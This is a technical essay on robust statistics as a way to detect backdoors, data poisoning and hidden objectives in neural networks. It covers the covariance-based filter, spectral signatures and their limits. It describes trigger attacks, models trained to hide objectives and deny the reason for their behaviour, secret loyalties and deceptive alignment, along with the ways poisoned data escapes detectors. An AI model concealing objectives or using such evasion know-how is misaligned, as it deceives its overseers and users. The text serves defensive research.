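# Robust statistics and the detection of deliberately hidden behaviours in trained neural networks

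## Hidden behaviours, internal representations and contaminated data

A neural network is a program that gets its behaviour from training. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights, which may number in the billions, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down, and so far nobody can reliably read it off the weights, so someone can plant a behaviour that ordinary testing misses. Robust statistics, which statisticians have developed since the 1960s, is the study of how to draw sound conclusions from a sample when a small part of it is wrong, possibly through deliberate tampering. In 2018 researchers began to apply its methods to the numbers inside networks, hoping that planted training examples would stand out there as a corrupted minority.

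Whether that hope is reasonable in a given setting depends on what counts as the sample and whether the sample contains a corrupted minority.

### Representations as points in space

Most networks compute in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and combines them using its weights to produce a new list. The list a layer produces for a given input is called that input's activation vector, or representation, at that layer. It can contain anywhere from dozens to many thousands of numbers.

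If a layer output only two numbers, each input would be a point on a plane, and a thousand inputs would form a cloud. The mean is the centre of the cloud. To get the variance along some direction, we project every point at a right angle onto a line in that direction and average the squared distances from the mean along the line. The covariance of the two coordinates is positive if points further to the right tend to be higher, and negative if they tend to be lower. The covariance matrix Σ is a small table of the coordinates' variances and covariances, and it gives the variance along any unit vector v as vᵀΣv. If the cloud is shaped like a slanted cigar, the variance is greatest along the cigar's length. That direction is the top eigenvector of Σ, and the variance along it is the top eigenvalue.

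Now let 950 of the thousand points form a round cloud centred on the origin, with variance 1 in every direction, and let the other 50 form an equally tight cloud centred six units higher up. The overall mean rises by only 0.3, which is easy to miss. The covariance changes a good deal more. If a share ε of the points comes from a group W and the rest from a group D, and Δ is the difference between the two groups' means, then

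Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The last term adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² of variance along the line joining the two centres and none at right angles to it. Here that is 0.05 × 0.95 × 36 = 1.71, so the vertical variance is 2.71, the horizontal variance is 1, and the top eigenvector points at the small group. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) named this kind of trace the spectral signature in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. They found it in the representations of image classifiers trained on poisoned data, but the raw pixels varied too much between images for the poisoned group to separate. Their explanation is that training tends to amplify a planted mark from layer to layer because the mark is a strong clue to the label.

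The idea can fail in the same picture if the clean cloud is stretched sideways until its horizontal variance is 9. The small group still adds its 1.71, but the top eigenvector is now horizontal, a direction unrelated to tampering. Whitening, which rescales the data so that the clean part has equal variance in every direction, would restore the signal. But it needs a good estimate of the clean covariance, which the defender has to get from a sample that contains poisoned points.

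### Backdoors, triggers and hidden objectives

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only on inputs meeting some condition. The trigger is that condition, or an input that meets it. In one attack by Tran and colleagues, the trigger is a single grey pixel near the bottom right of a photograph of an aeroplane, and a network trained on the poisoned data labels the marked photograph a bird. With as few as 250 poisoned images, 5% of one class, their networks classified close to 90% of the marked images as the attacker's chosen class. The networks still scored 92–93% on the ordinary test images, as a cleanly trained network does, so a test set without the pixel would not have revealed the backdoor.

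Language models, which are networks trained to continue text, can also carry backdoors. The developers of Gaperon-8B gave it a harmless one for research, in which a Latin phrase of nine tokens (words or pieces of words) switches the model from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces how that switch works inside the network.

A hidden objective is a goal trained into a model and concealed in ordinary use, and it may have no trigger. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) gives the best-known worked example. Chatbots learn partly from a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of a human judge. Anthropic's researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing 52 invented flaws in such reward models, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. They then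 trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws. It also exploited flaws outside the 47, which is the main reason to call this an objective rather than 47 separate habits. Further training taught the model never to admit why it behaved this way, so it would add chocolate to a sushi recipe and offer only a vague remark about depth of flavour.

A model can also have an objective that it pursues only when triggered. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) distinguishes a secret loyalty that a password activates from one that the model pursues all the time. Other behaviours fall between these two and appear only on some topics. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours. These range from flattery, which appears in many answers, to secret geopolitical loyalties, which may appear only when the subject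 comes up.

Models trained to have a hidden behaviour do not always show it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out. It also had to do so more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B model, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference lying wholly above 20 percentage points. Seven models passed. A detector may find nothing in the other six because they show little of the intended behaviour.

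### Who, if anyone, put it there

The weakest attacker can only supply training data. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual situation, in which a developer runs the training but collects examples from outside sources that an attacker may have reached. The attacker in the Tran experiments is of this kind, but can also see the training data and knows the network's design. Such an attacker can affect the network only through a training run that the defender controls, and the poisoned examples stay in the data set, where the defender can look for them.

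An attacker who runs the training has far more freedom. Cinà and colleagues give the case of a customer who sends a data set to an outside firm and gets back a finished model. The customer can check little beyond the model's accuracy on held-out examples. Screening the customer's own copy of the data may find nothing, because the firm could have trained on different data. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the training data altogether and lets the attacker alter the model in any way, provided it still behaves the same on almost all inputs. An employee with access to the weights could be in this position. Forethought also includes misaligned AI systems among the possible attackers. Such a system might supply data or run the training.

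Hidden behaviours can also arise without anyone intending them. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on a mixture of ordinary helpful chat and programming answers with security holes. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, the model gave bad answers to fewer than 0.4% of a standard set of questions unrelated to programming. When it was instructed to format its answers to the same questions as a Python string, the rate was 22.3%. The experimenters had deliberately included the insecure code, but they had not trained the model to treat the format as a signal. The format acted as a signal because it resembled the training data.

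Models may learn to misbehave without bad data. According to *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), fine-tuning the small model Llama-3.2-3B on well-behaved examples about privacy left it misaligned on 31.2% of privacy tests, with much smaller effects, or none, on other subjects. A released model offers another possible case. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time in a neutral setting and 27.2% when told that the client was an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that anyone had trained the model to do this, but said it lacked the information to determine the cause.

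Christiano and colleagues discuss the most worrying version, which they call deceptive alignment, in which a system learns to cooperate when there are cues that it is in training and to stop when those cues are missing. They use backdoors as an analogy but acknowledge that it is imperfect. In their formal game, the attacker must cope with a randomly chosen trigger, while a training process has no such constraint. On the other hand, a developer worried about deceptive alignment can examine the whole training history, which the buyer of a tampered model cannot.

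Unintended hidden behaviours are awkward for robust statistics because, if every training example is acceptable by itself, the training set has no poisoned part to remove.

### Two models of contamination

Work in robust statistics has to specify exactly what the adversary may do. In Huber's 1964 contamination model, each data point comes independently from the mixture (1 − ε)D + εQ, where D is the clean distribution, Q is any distribution the adversary chooses, and ε is the contamination share. The adversary may know D and the algorithm, but must choose Q before the data are drawn.

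Adversarial contamination, which most of the literature calls strong contamination, is harsher. The adversary sees all n points drawn from D, then replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, points out that this adversary has two advantages: it sees the data first, and it can delete good points as well as add bad ones.

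Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, note that letting an adversary see the data before contaminating it doesn't change the number of samples needed to estimate a mean. But they prove that it does increase the number needed for the simpler job of testing whether the mean is zero. In high dimensions, the increase is by a factor of roughly 1/ε, where ε is the contaminated fraction, or about a hundredfold at 1% contamination. The gap remains even if the adversary can only add points. They suggest that keeping training data secret might be a partial defence against poisoning, though the benefit may be only theoretical, because they also give evidence that it disappears for algorithms fast enough to run.

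In these definitions, "clean" is narrower than "harmless" and means that the good points come from a distribution D known to be well behaved, such as a bell curve or any distribution whose variance stays below a fixed limit in every direction. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) shows with a small example why some such condition is unavoidable. In the example, a distribution on the number line puts probability ε on its mean and spreads the rest thinly. Without an adversary, the mean is easy to find by drawing points until some value comes up twice. An adversary who can replace a share ε of the sample can remove every copy of the mean, and with them the information needed to find it.

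Even when the clean distribution D is well-behaved, more data does not drive the error to zero if the contaminated share ε stays fixed. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls Huber's model "quite pessimistic" for this reason. Modern algorithms do achieve an error that depends on ε but not on the number of dimensions. The contaminated share must also stay below one half, because beyond that nothing in the data identifies the clean part.

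Poisoned training sets fit these models only roughly. Tran and colleagues use Huber's mixture in their proofs, but an attacker who has read the training set is closer to the adversarial kind, except that they cannot delete examples. A deeper mismatch is that both models assume the good points stay fixed whatever the adversary does to the others. A network learns its representations from the poisoned and clean examples together, so the poison can shift the clean points as well. At best, the theory applies once the network is fixed, and only if that network's clean representations are well behaved, which they may not be. For example, a class of bird photographs might include a few dozen taken against snow. An innocent group like this adds variance along one direction just as a poisoned group does, so the covariance alone is not enough for a defender to distinguish them.

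### Three detection tasks and the sample behind each

Detecting a hidden behaviour can mean three different jobs, and evidence about one often says little about the others.

Screening training examples is the task closest to classical robust statistics. The defender trains a network on the data set, computes a representation of every example, and removes the outliers. The population is the set of training examples, and ε is the poisoned share. The defender can partly control ε by choosing which examples to analyse together. In the grey-pixel experiments, the 250 poisoned images make up about 0.5% of all the training data, but they all carry the same label. Tran and colleagues examine one label at a time, which raises ε to about 5% for that label.

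An auditor judging whether a finished model carries a hidden behaviour has the model's weights but often no training data. A contamination share makes sense here only for a collection of models, such as a public repository in which someone has tampered with a few. To apply robust statistics literally, a defender would therefore need many comparable models, most of them without hidden behaviours. All 56 models in AuditBench carry a planted behaviour. This is not a flaw in a benchmark for auditors, but it means that they cannot identify the altered models by looking for outliers.

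In practice, defenders work around this by running the one model on many prompts and studying the results. The sample then consists of prompts, so the test looks for unusual prompts rather than an unusual model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model with a backdoor tied to Harry Potter on 518 groups of ten prompts. One group was about Harry Potter, and its anomaly score reached about 5.9 standard deviations. The signal was strong even though that group made up only 0.2% of the pool, but it depended on someone having included prompts about Harry Potter.

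A monitor flags inputs at run time, when the model is already in use. The population is the stream of incoming inputs, and ε is the share that meets the trigger. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) assume that the defender has the model's weights and a small trusted set of inputs on which the model is known to behave normally. Their method changes the weights slightly, many times, and records how the model's error on each trusted input varies. If the error on a new input varies in step with the errors on the trusted ones, the model is probably handling it by the same internal means. Otherwise, the monitor flags it. The trusted set is important because it provides a clean standard from outside the stream. Without it, the defender would have to learn what is normal from live traffic, which is a contaminated sample.

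Unlike someone judging a finished model, a run-time monitor receives the trigger if an attacker ever uses it. Christiano and colleagues chose to study this task partly because cryptographic constructions can make a backdoor undetectable to a defender who has the model but no suspect input. But the attacker controls the timing, so the monitor may receive no triggered inputs for a year and then only one.

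### When there is no corrupted minority

The extra variance from a poisoned group is ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², which is zero when ε is 0 or 1.

At ε = 0 the sample contains no triggered input. If someone ran Gaperon-8B on a million English sentences, none containing the Latin trigger phrase, and applied the best robust estimator to all the representations, there would be no outlying group to find. The backdoor might still have left some mark on the weights or slightly shifted the representations of ordinary text, but detecting such effects is a different problem, for which the theory of contaminated samples offers no guarantee.

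At ε = 1 the hidden objective acts on every input, so all the points shift together and none stand out as outliers. To detect the shift, a defender would need to compare them with points from an untampered version of the same model, which is often unavailable. Shares between one half and 1 are in a sense worse, because a robust estimator will treat the tampered majority as clean and report the untampered remainder as outliers. It is not obvious where Anthropic's model that flatters reward models falls on this scale. Its objective has no trigger, but it adds chocolate only to recipes, and one would have to measure whether recipe prompts form a separate group at some layer.

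Triggered inputs must be a minority, but Δ must also be large, and research on the Gaperon models gives some reason to doubt that it will be. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* found that the trigger's signal travels through the middle layers at right angles to the direction that encodes language, so simple classifiers still label the triggered text as English. A covariance test might detect that signal, because it can pick up extra variance in any direction. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) draws a less encouraging conclusion from the same family of models: if backdoors planted in pretraining work through the model's normal mechanisms, methods that look for unusual activations can miss them. Triggered inputs would count towards ε, but their activations would lie in the middle of the clean cloud.

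## What robust estimation guarantees about a contaminated sample

Robust estimation, in its basic form, is a way to estimate the mean of a clean distribution from a sample in which an adversary has tampered with a share ε of the points. Finding the tampered points is a separate task, and it is the one that matters for poisoned training data. The same calculation is often used for both, so it is easy to mistake a guarantee about the estimate for a guarantee that the tampered points will be found.

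### Why the obvious estimators fail

An adversary who controls a single point in a million can shift the mean by any amount by placing that point far enough away. For data on a number line, the median limits the error. Suppose the clean points follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the adversary adds points far to the right until they make up 5% of the sample. The median rises to 0.066, however far out the bad points lie. When the contaminated fraction ε is small, the median's error is roughly proportional to ε.

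In many dimensions, taking the median of each coordinate separately can give a worse estimate than the ordinary mean. Suppose the representations have 4,096 coordinates, each following the same bell curve independently of the others, and an adversary puts 5% of the sample in a tight cluster one unit above the true mean in every coordinate. The median of each coordinate is then off by 0.066, which puts the full estimate 0.066 × √4,096, or about 4.2, from the true mean. The ordinary mean is off by only 0.05 × 64 = 3.2. The University of Washington lecture notes *Robust mean estimation in high dimensions* (2025) give the general rule that estimating each coordinate separately leads to an error of order ε√d, where ε is the contaminated fraction and d is the number of dimensions. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*,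 saw the effect in simulations, where several classical substitutes for the mean did worse than the mean once contamination was heavy.

Removing suspicious points coordinate by coordinate fails on the same cluster, because each bad point is no more than one standard deviation from the mean in any coordinate, which is unremarkable. Checking each point's overall distance from the centre also fails. A clean point deviates a little in every coordinate, so its distance is almost always close to √d, here 64, and the bad points are also at distance 64.

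The bad points are easy to see, though, if we project the sample onto the right line. Along the diagonal that rises equally in every coordinate, the clean points have a standard deviation of 1 and the bad ones sit at 64. The difficulty is finding that line among all the possible directions.

The Tukey median is a classical estimator that does check every direction. It scores each candidate centre by the smallest number of points that any plane through it leaves on one side, and picks the candidate with the highest score. For Gaussian data its error is of order ε in any dimension. But computing it is NP-hard, meaning that no known fast method always works. Diakonikolas and Kane describe an alternative with the same accuracy, but its running time grows as 2^d. According to the textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, for decades every known high-dimensional estimator was either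 hard to compute or very sensitive to outliers. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues, 2017) quotes Peter Huber's 1997 complaint that the available methods seemed unable to handle a table of 2,000 rows and 50 columns.

### The filter algorithm

In 2016, two groups independently found computationally tractable methods for robust estimation in high dimensions. Most later work builds on the filter, a method that Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*.

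If a share ε of the points moves the mean by δ in some direction, those points must lie on average δ/ε away in that direction. They add about ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance along it. In the example above, a shift of 3.2 caused by 5% of the points adds about 205 to the variance along the diagonal, where clean data has a variance of 1. So bad points cannot move the mean far without inflating the variance in some direction, and the direction of greatest variance is routine to compute even in thousands of dimensions.

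Assume first that the data are scaled so that the clean part has variance 1 in every direction. The filter then works as follows.

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the points that remain.
2. Find the top eigenvalue of the covariance matrix and its eigenvector, the direction in which the points vary most.
3. If the eigenvalue is no larger than clean data would produce, stop and report the mean.
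4. Otherwise, project every point onto the eigenvector and remove points that lie too far out.
5. Go back to step 1 with the points that are left.

The cutoff for "too far out" depends on how the clean data are distributed. If they are Gaussian, the filter looks for a distance beyond which the sample has many more points than a Gaussian would produce. In a sample of 1,000, about three points should lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. If 40 do, most of the 40 are probably bad, and the filter removes them all. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that for small enough ε such a distance exists whenever the variance is clearly too high, and that fewer than a third of the points removed are clean.

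If we know only a bound on the clean data's variance, the filter has no curve to compare the data with. It instead picks its cut-off at random, so that a point's chance of removal is proportional to its squared distance from the mean along the eigenvector. On average, this removes at least as many bad points as good ones, and the total loss of good points stays of order ε.

Both versions remove some clean points by design. Diakonikolas and Kane note that an older method, which was designed to remove only outliers, had errors that grew with the dimension.

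The proof that the filter works depends mostly on step 3. Suppose that a share ε of bad points remains and that their average position is a distance r from the mean of the clean points. The variance along the line between the two is then at least about 1 + εr². If the top eigenvalue is only 1 + λ, then εr² is at most about λ. The bad points move the mean by εr, which is therefore at most about √(ελ). A defender can therefore compute the top eigenvalue from the contaminated sample and use it to limit how wrong the mean can be.

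This holds only if the clean points are stable, meaning that deleting any share ε of them changes their mean by at most δ and their variance in any direction by at most δ²/ε. Otherwise an adversary could delete clean points to lower the variance, then use the slack to hide bad ones. With stability, the final error is of order δ + √(ελ).

### Error bounds and sample sizes

The values of δ and λ depend on how well behaved the clean data are. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove these bounds for the filter and its extension to covariances, leaving out constants in the errors, and constants and logarithmic factors in the sample sizes:

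| Quantity | Clean data | Error | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | variance at most σ² in every direction | σ√ε | d/ε |
| Mean | Gaussian, scaled to variance 1 in every direction | ε√log(1/ε) | d/ε² |
| Covariance | Gaussian | ε log(1/ε), relative to the true covariance | d²/ε² |

At 1% contamination, the first error is 0.1σ and the second is about 0.02 standard deviations. Neither depends on the dimension d. The bound for Gaussian means also holds for other distributions whose tails are as thin as a Gaussian's.

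No method can guarantee an error below order σ√ε if it assumes only a bound on the variance. For exactly Gaussian data, unlimited computing time would allow an error of order ε. A more elaborate filter achieves this error quickly if the adversary can only add points. If the adversary can also delete points, Diakonikolas and Kane cite evidence that any improvement on ε√log(1/ε) would take impractically long. *High-Dimensional Statistics* lists robust estimation among several problems where fast algorithms seem to fall short of what the data would permit.

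The sample sizes are more of a problem for neural networks. With 4,096 dimensions and 5% contamination, d/ε is about 82,000 and d/ε² is about 1.6 million. Estimating the covariance takes d²/ε² samples, or about 6.7 billion. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) uses representations of this dimension, with 5,000 images for each label.

In theory, accuracy gets worse gradually as the sample shrinks below the required size. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019) proves an error bound for a faster algorithm related to the filter, with an added term of order √(d/n), where n is the number of points. The mean of n clean points would have this same error.

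In practice, the standard filter can do much worse than the plain mean. Anderson and Phillips ran it on 500 points in 500 dimensions, with 10% contamination, and its error was 13.49, against 2.47 for the plain mean. The filter failed because its standard code stops only when the top eigenvalue falls below 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), which is about 1.7 here. With as many dimensions as points, even clean Gaussian data have a top eigenvalue of about 4, because the sample variance in some directions is by chance much larger than the true variance. The filter therefore kept removing points until almost none were left. When Anderson and Phillips used a threshold based on (1 + √(d/n))², which allows for this effect, the error fell to 1.07. Averaging only the 450 or so clean points would give an error of about 1.05.

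For 5,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, the same formula gives a top eigenvalue of about 3.6 for clean data whose true variance is 1 in every direction. A defender who treated any value above 1 as a sign of tampering would therefore flag every data set.

Estimating the mean of real representations may take fewer samples than their dimension suggests. As Anderson and Phillips point out, the expected squared error of a sample mean is the total variance over all directions divided by n, so data that vary mostly along a few directions behave as if they had fewer dimensions. But this uneven variance also causes problems for a filter that looks for directions with unusually high variance.

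### An accurate mean with the bad points still in the sample

The filter stops once the remaining points have acceptable variance in every direction. Bad points may still be among them, but they no longer move the mean much.

The contaminated points that a filter leaves in the sample can even be far from the clean mean. Suppose the clean data have variance at most 1 in every direction, and the filter uses the stopping threshold of 9 that Diakonikolas and colleagues give for this case. If 1% of the sample is a tight cluster 20 standard deviations from the clean mean, the cluster adds 0.01 × 0.99 × 400, or about 4, to the variance along one line. The top eigenvalue is therefore at most about 5, and the filter stops in the first round without removing any points. The mean is off by 0.2 standard deviations, which is in line with a guarantee of order √ε = 0.1. The filter has therefore estimated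 the mean successfully, but if the cluster is a set of poisoned training examples, all of them are still in the sample.

Bad points can also go undetected if they are spread out. Suppose that 250 bad points among 5,000 each lie 64 units from the centre in 4,096 dimensions, as clean points do, but in random directions. Their effects largely cancel, moving the mean by only about 0.2, compared with 3.2 if they were clustered together. It may be impossible even in principle to distinguish such points from clean ones. *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation*, a chapter of Diakonikolas and Kane's 2023 textbook, limits the task to finding "consequential outliers", those that can change the estimate substantially. Poisoned examples with a common trigger are more likely to share a direction, but the theory does not guarantee that they will.

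When estimating a mean, it is reasonable to ignore points that barely affect the result. But a network does more than average its training data. It can learn a rule from a small group of examples if nothing else in the data contradicts it, and clean photographs don't contradict a backdoor because they lack the trigger. Hayase and colleagues added 125 poisoned images to the 5,000 clean ones of a label, and the backdoor worked on 63% of test images with the trigger. When the number of poisoned images was between about 64 and 256, removing the images furthest out along the top eigenvector and retraining did not get rid of the backdoor. This was a single removal step rather than the full filter, but it used the same direction and had the same limitation, which is that a small enough group hardly affects the overall covariance.

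One could apply robust estimation to the gradients used in training. A gradient is the change in the weights that would most reduce the error on one example, and a training algorithm averages the gradients of many examples at each step. Diakonikolas and Kane describe how to replace this average with a robust estimate, which for many learning problems provably protects against an adversary who wants to ruin the model's overall accuracy. A backdoor, however, leaves overall accuracy intact. Tran and colleagues tried methods of this kind on their poisoned data sets and report that they could not reliably detect the corrupted examples.

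Dong and colleagues treat finding outliers as a task in its own right. They note that a score based on the top eigenvector misses bad points that lie in a perpendicular direction. This only slows the filter, because an adversary who uses d perpendicular directions can force it to run up to d rounds. Scoring points by their overall distance instead misses a group that shares a direction but lies no further out than clean points.

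The quantum entropy score adds up a point's squared distances from the mean along all the eigenvectors, with weights that grow exponentially with the variance along each. The parameter α sets how steeply the weights grow. At α = 0 the score is the ordinary squared distance, up to scale, and as α grows the top eigenvector comes to dominate. Intermediate values did better than either extreme in experiments. The theorems cover only the accuracy of the estimated mean, so the evidence that the scores find bad points is experimental.

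### How far out clean points may lie

Whether a distant group of points looks suspicious depends on what we assume about the clean data. Suppose we assume only that the clean distribution has variance at most σ². It could then have a share ε/2 of its points at σ/√ε, another ε/2 at −σ/√ε and the rest at zero, because its variance would be ε × σ²/ε = σ². With ε = 1%, the outer points are 10σ from the mean, so a defender who assumes only this variance bound cannot rule out that a group of 1% at that distance is clean. If the clean data are Gaussian, only 1% of them lie more than 2.6σ from the mean, so a group of that size at 10σ cannot be clean.

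The error bounds follow from these distances. Two clean distributions can be identical except that the second has a share ε of its points moved from the centre out to about σ/√ε on one side. Their means then differ by about ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε. An adversary who controls a share ε of the sample can make either distribution look like the other, so no estimator can guarantee an error below half that difference. For thin-tailed data, the outermost share ε lies only about √log(1/ε) standard deviations out, and multiplying by ε gives an error bound of about ε√log(1/ε) standard deviations.

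How much a filter lets through depends on the same assumptions. With the threshold of 9 for data of limited variance, a cluster containing 1% of the sample can lie up to 28 standard deviations away without triggering the filter. With the Gaussian threshold of 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), the limit is about 3.7 standard deviations, provided the cluster is as wide as the clean data and the sample is large enough to make sampling noise negligible. The limit of 28 comes from generous constants in a proof, and a careful implementation could lower it, but not much below 10 without rejecting data that the limited-variance assumption allows.

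A defender would like to assume that representations are Gaussian, and Anderson and Phillips tested this on real language models, though small ones by current standards. They collected 400 sentences in which "field" means a piece of farmland and computed the vector that each of four models, including BERT, assigns to the word. They then replaced a growing share of these vectors with ones from sentences about fields of study. The filter failed badly on all four models, even with the corrected stopping rule. It also did worse than the plain mean when there was no contamination, apparently because it classified ordinary variation in the language as tampering. A version using quantum entropy scores nearly matched the mean of the clean vectors, but only when they forced it to stop after removing twice as many points as they expected to be bad.

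Genuine minorities in a sample are at particular risk of being removed as outliers. Diakonikolas and colleagues applied their filter to genetic data from 1,387 Europeans after adding artificial noise points. On clean data, the two main directions of variation roughly reproduce a map of Europe, and the filter recovered most of that map. It also removed data from real people, especially those from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The sample had only four people from Turkey, and Diakonikolas and colleagues think it reasonable for a robust method to treat them as outliers. A filter could likewise remove the bird photographs taken against snow from a training set.

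The assumption is also not easy to check beforehand. The University of Washington notes discuss resilience, a property close to stability that holds if no small set of points has much influence on the mean. They cite a proof that certifying resilience is NP-hard for some parameter settings, assuming a certain conjecture in complexity theory. This result concerns the worst case, and ordinary data may be easier to certify.

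### When the bad points stand apart

To guarantee that the bad points can be found, one has to assume something about them as well. Tran and colleagues assume that they form a group whose mean is far from the clean mean. Let the clean points come from a distribution D and the bad ones from W, both with variance at most σ² in every direction, and let Δ be the difference between the two means. Their lemma states that if ε is below one half and

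‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then the top eigenvector of the mixture separates the two groups. More precisely, there is a threshold such that less than a share ε of the clean points lie further than it from the overall mean along that eigenvector, and less than a share ε of the bad points lie closer.

The derivation starts from the covariance of the mixture. The overall mean lies on the line between the two group means, at a distance ε‖Δ‖ from the clean one and (1 − ε)‖Δ‖ from the bad one. Each group contributes its own covariance plus a term for the offset of its mean, weighted by its share. The two offset terms add up to [(1 − ε)ε² + ε(1 − ε)²]ΔΔᵀ, and the bracket simplifies to ε(1 − ε). This gives the formula from the earlier example with two clouds:

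Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The top eigenvector v need not point exactly along Δ, so we have to show that it comes close. Let a be the distance between the two group means after projection onto v. The variance along Δ is at least ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², and the variance along v is at least as large, because v is the direction of greatest variance. On the other hand, the variance along v cannot exceed σ² + ε(1 − ε)a². Putting the two together,

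a² ≥ ‖Δ‖² − σ²/(ε(1 − ε)).

If ‖Δ‖² is at least 6σ²/ε and ε is below one half, the subtracted term is at most a third of ‖Δ‖². So a² is at least two thirds of ‖Δ‖², which is at least 4σ²/ε, and a is at least 2σ/√ε.

By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction ε of the points in any distribution with variance at most σ² can lie further than σ/√ε from the mean. This is the same distance as in the example of innocent outliers. Since the projected means are at least 2σ/√ε apart, a single cut between them leaves at most a fraction ε of each group on the wrong side.

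The detection score measures distance from the overall mean, in either direction, and the overall mean is shifted slightly towards the bad group. Allowing for this multiplies a by 1 − 2ε in the last step, a factor missing from the published proof. The condition is still just sufficient at ε = 5%, but at 10% the argument guarantees that about 83% of the bad points lie beyond the threshold, rather than 90%. Tran and colleagues call their constants somewhat arbitrary, and a slightly larger one restores the guarantee.

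The required separation is √(6/0.1)σ ≈ 7.7σ when 10% of the points are bad and √(6/0.05)σ ≈ 11σ when 5% are. It keeps growing as the share of bad points shrinks.

Even when the separation condition holds, in the worst case half of the points beyond the threshold could be clean at ε = 5%. There are 19 times as many clean points as bad ones, and up to 5% of the clean points may lie beyond the threshold. The separation would be much better for thin-tailed data.

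The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The small cloud in the earlier example was only six standard deviations from the rest, much less than 11σ, yet the top eigenvector pointed towards it. If both clouds are Gaussian, a threshold halfway between them classifies more than 99% of each group correctly. The lemma requires the larger distance because it covers every pair of distributions with bounded variance, including those with distant but legitimate outliers.

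It also scales with σ, which must be at least the clean data's standard deviation in its most variable direction. For the stretched cloud described earlier, σ is 3, so the required separation at 5% rises from 11 units to 33. Accurate whitening would bring it back to 11.

The results above assume an infinitely large sample. For a finite sample, Tran and colleagues raise the requirement to ‖Δ‖² ≥ 10σ²/ε, which means a separation of 10σ at 10% contamination and 14σ at 5%. They also require on the order of (d log n)/ε points. At 5% contamination and 4,096 dimensions, that is at least 82,000 points, up to a constant factor, while the usual experiments have 5,000 images per label. The lemma gives a reason to expect a spectral signature when the two groups are far enough apart, but its finite-sample version cannot guarantee one with so few images.

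## Proofs that some hidden behaviours cannot be detected

The separation lemma guarantees a spectral signature only when the poisoned examples lie far from the clean ones, and an attacker need not put them there. For several kinds of attacker, researchers have shown that no test works without this condition, or that finding one would require solving a problem that modern cryptography assumes is hard. The results differ greatly in how much the attacker has to control and in how closely the networks resemble those in real use.

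### Poisoned examples that look like natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that a defender who assumes nothing about the data cannot identify an attacker's work, even if the attacker only poisons training examples. The defender in their setting has the whole training set and can train any number of networks on it.

Khaddaj and colleagues argue by example and do not offer a formal theorem. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels alone. Networks trained on the result leaned towards "cat" whenever someone added a hat to a picture of something else, so the hat worked as a trigger. But each altered training image showed a correctly labelled cat in a hat, as a real photograph might have. In another example, ordinary ImageNet networks tend to answer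 "tennis ball" when a tennis ball appears in a picture of something else, so an attacker can use the ball as a trigger without altering the training set.

Suppose an attacker added the hats to one data set, while the photographers behind a second, identical data set liked cats in hats. Any test that uses only the data must give the same answer for both. More data or computing power would not help, because the data sets differ only in how the images came about.

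Robust estimation avoids this problem by making assumptions about the clean data, but nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence against poisoning relies on some assumption, stated or not, and that an attacker can try to violate it. Spectral methods assume that poisoned and clean examples separate in the network's representations. Other methods assume that the trigger is small, which is false if the trigger is a hat, or that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve the network's performance on clean ones.

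This may matter less to a defender who only wants a network that outsiders can't manipulate, because the tennis ball is a weakness whether or not anyone planted it. Khaddaj and colleagues take roughly this view in their own proposal, which is to assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data and look for that feature.

Here, a feature is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains a hat". Let g(k) be a network's average performance on examples with the feature when its training set contains exactly k other examples with it. The feature's strength at k is g(k + 1) − g(k), the benefit of one more such example. The assumption is that, in a data set with p poisoned examples, the backdoor is stronger than every other feature that p examples share, by at least some margin δ. The comparison uses a single k, which is a fixed fraction of p.

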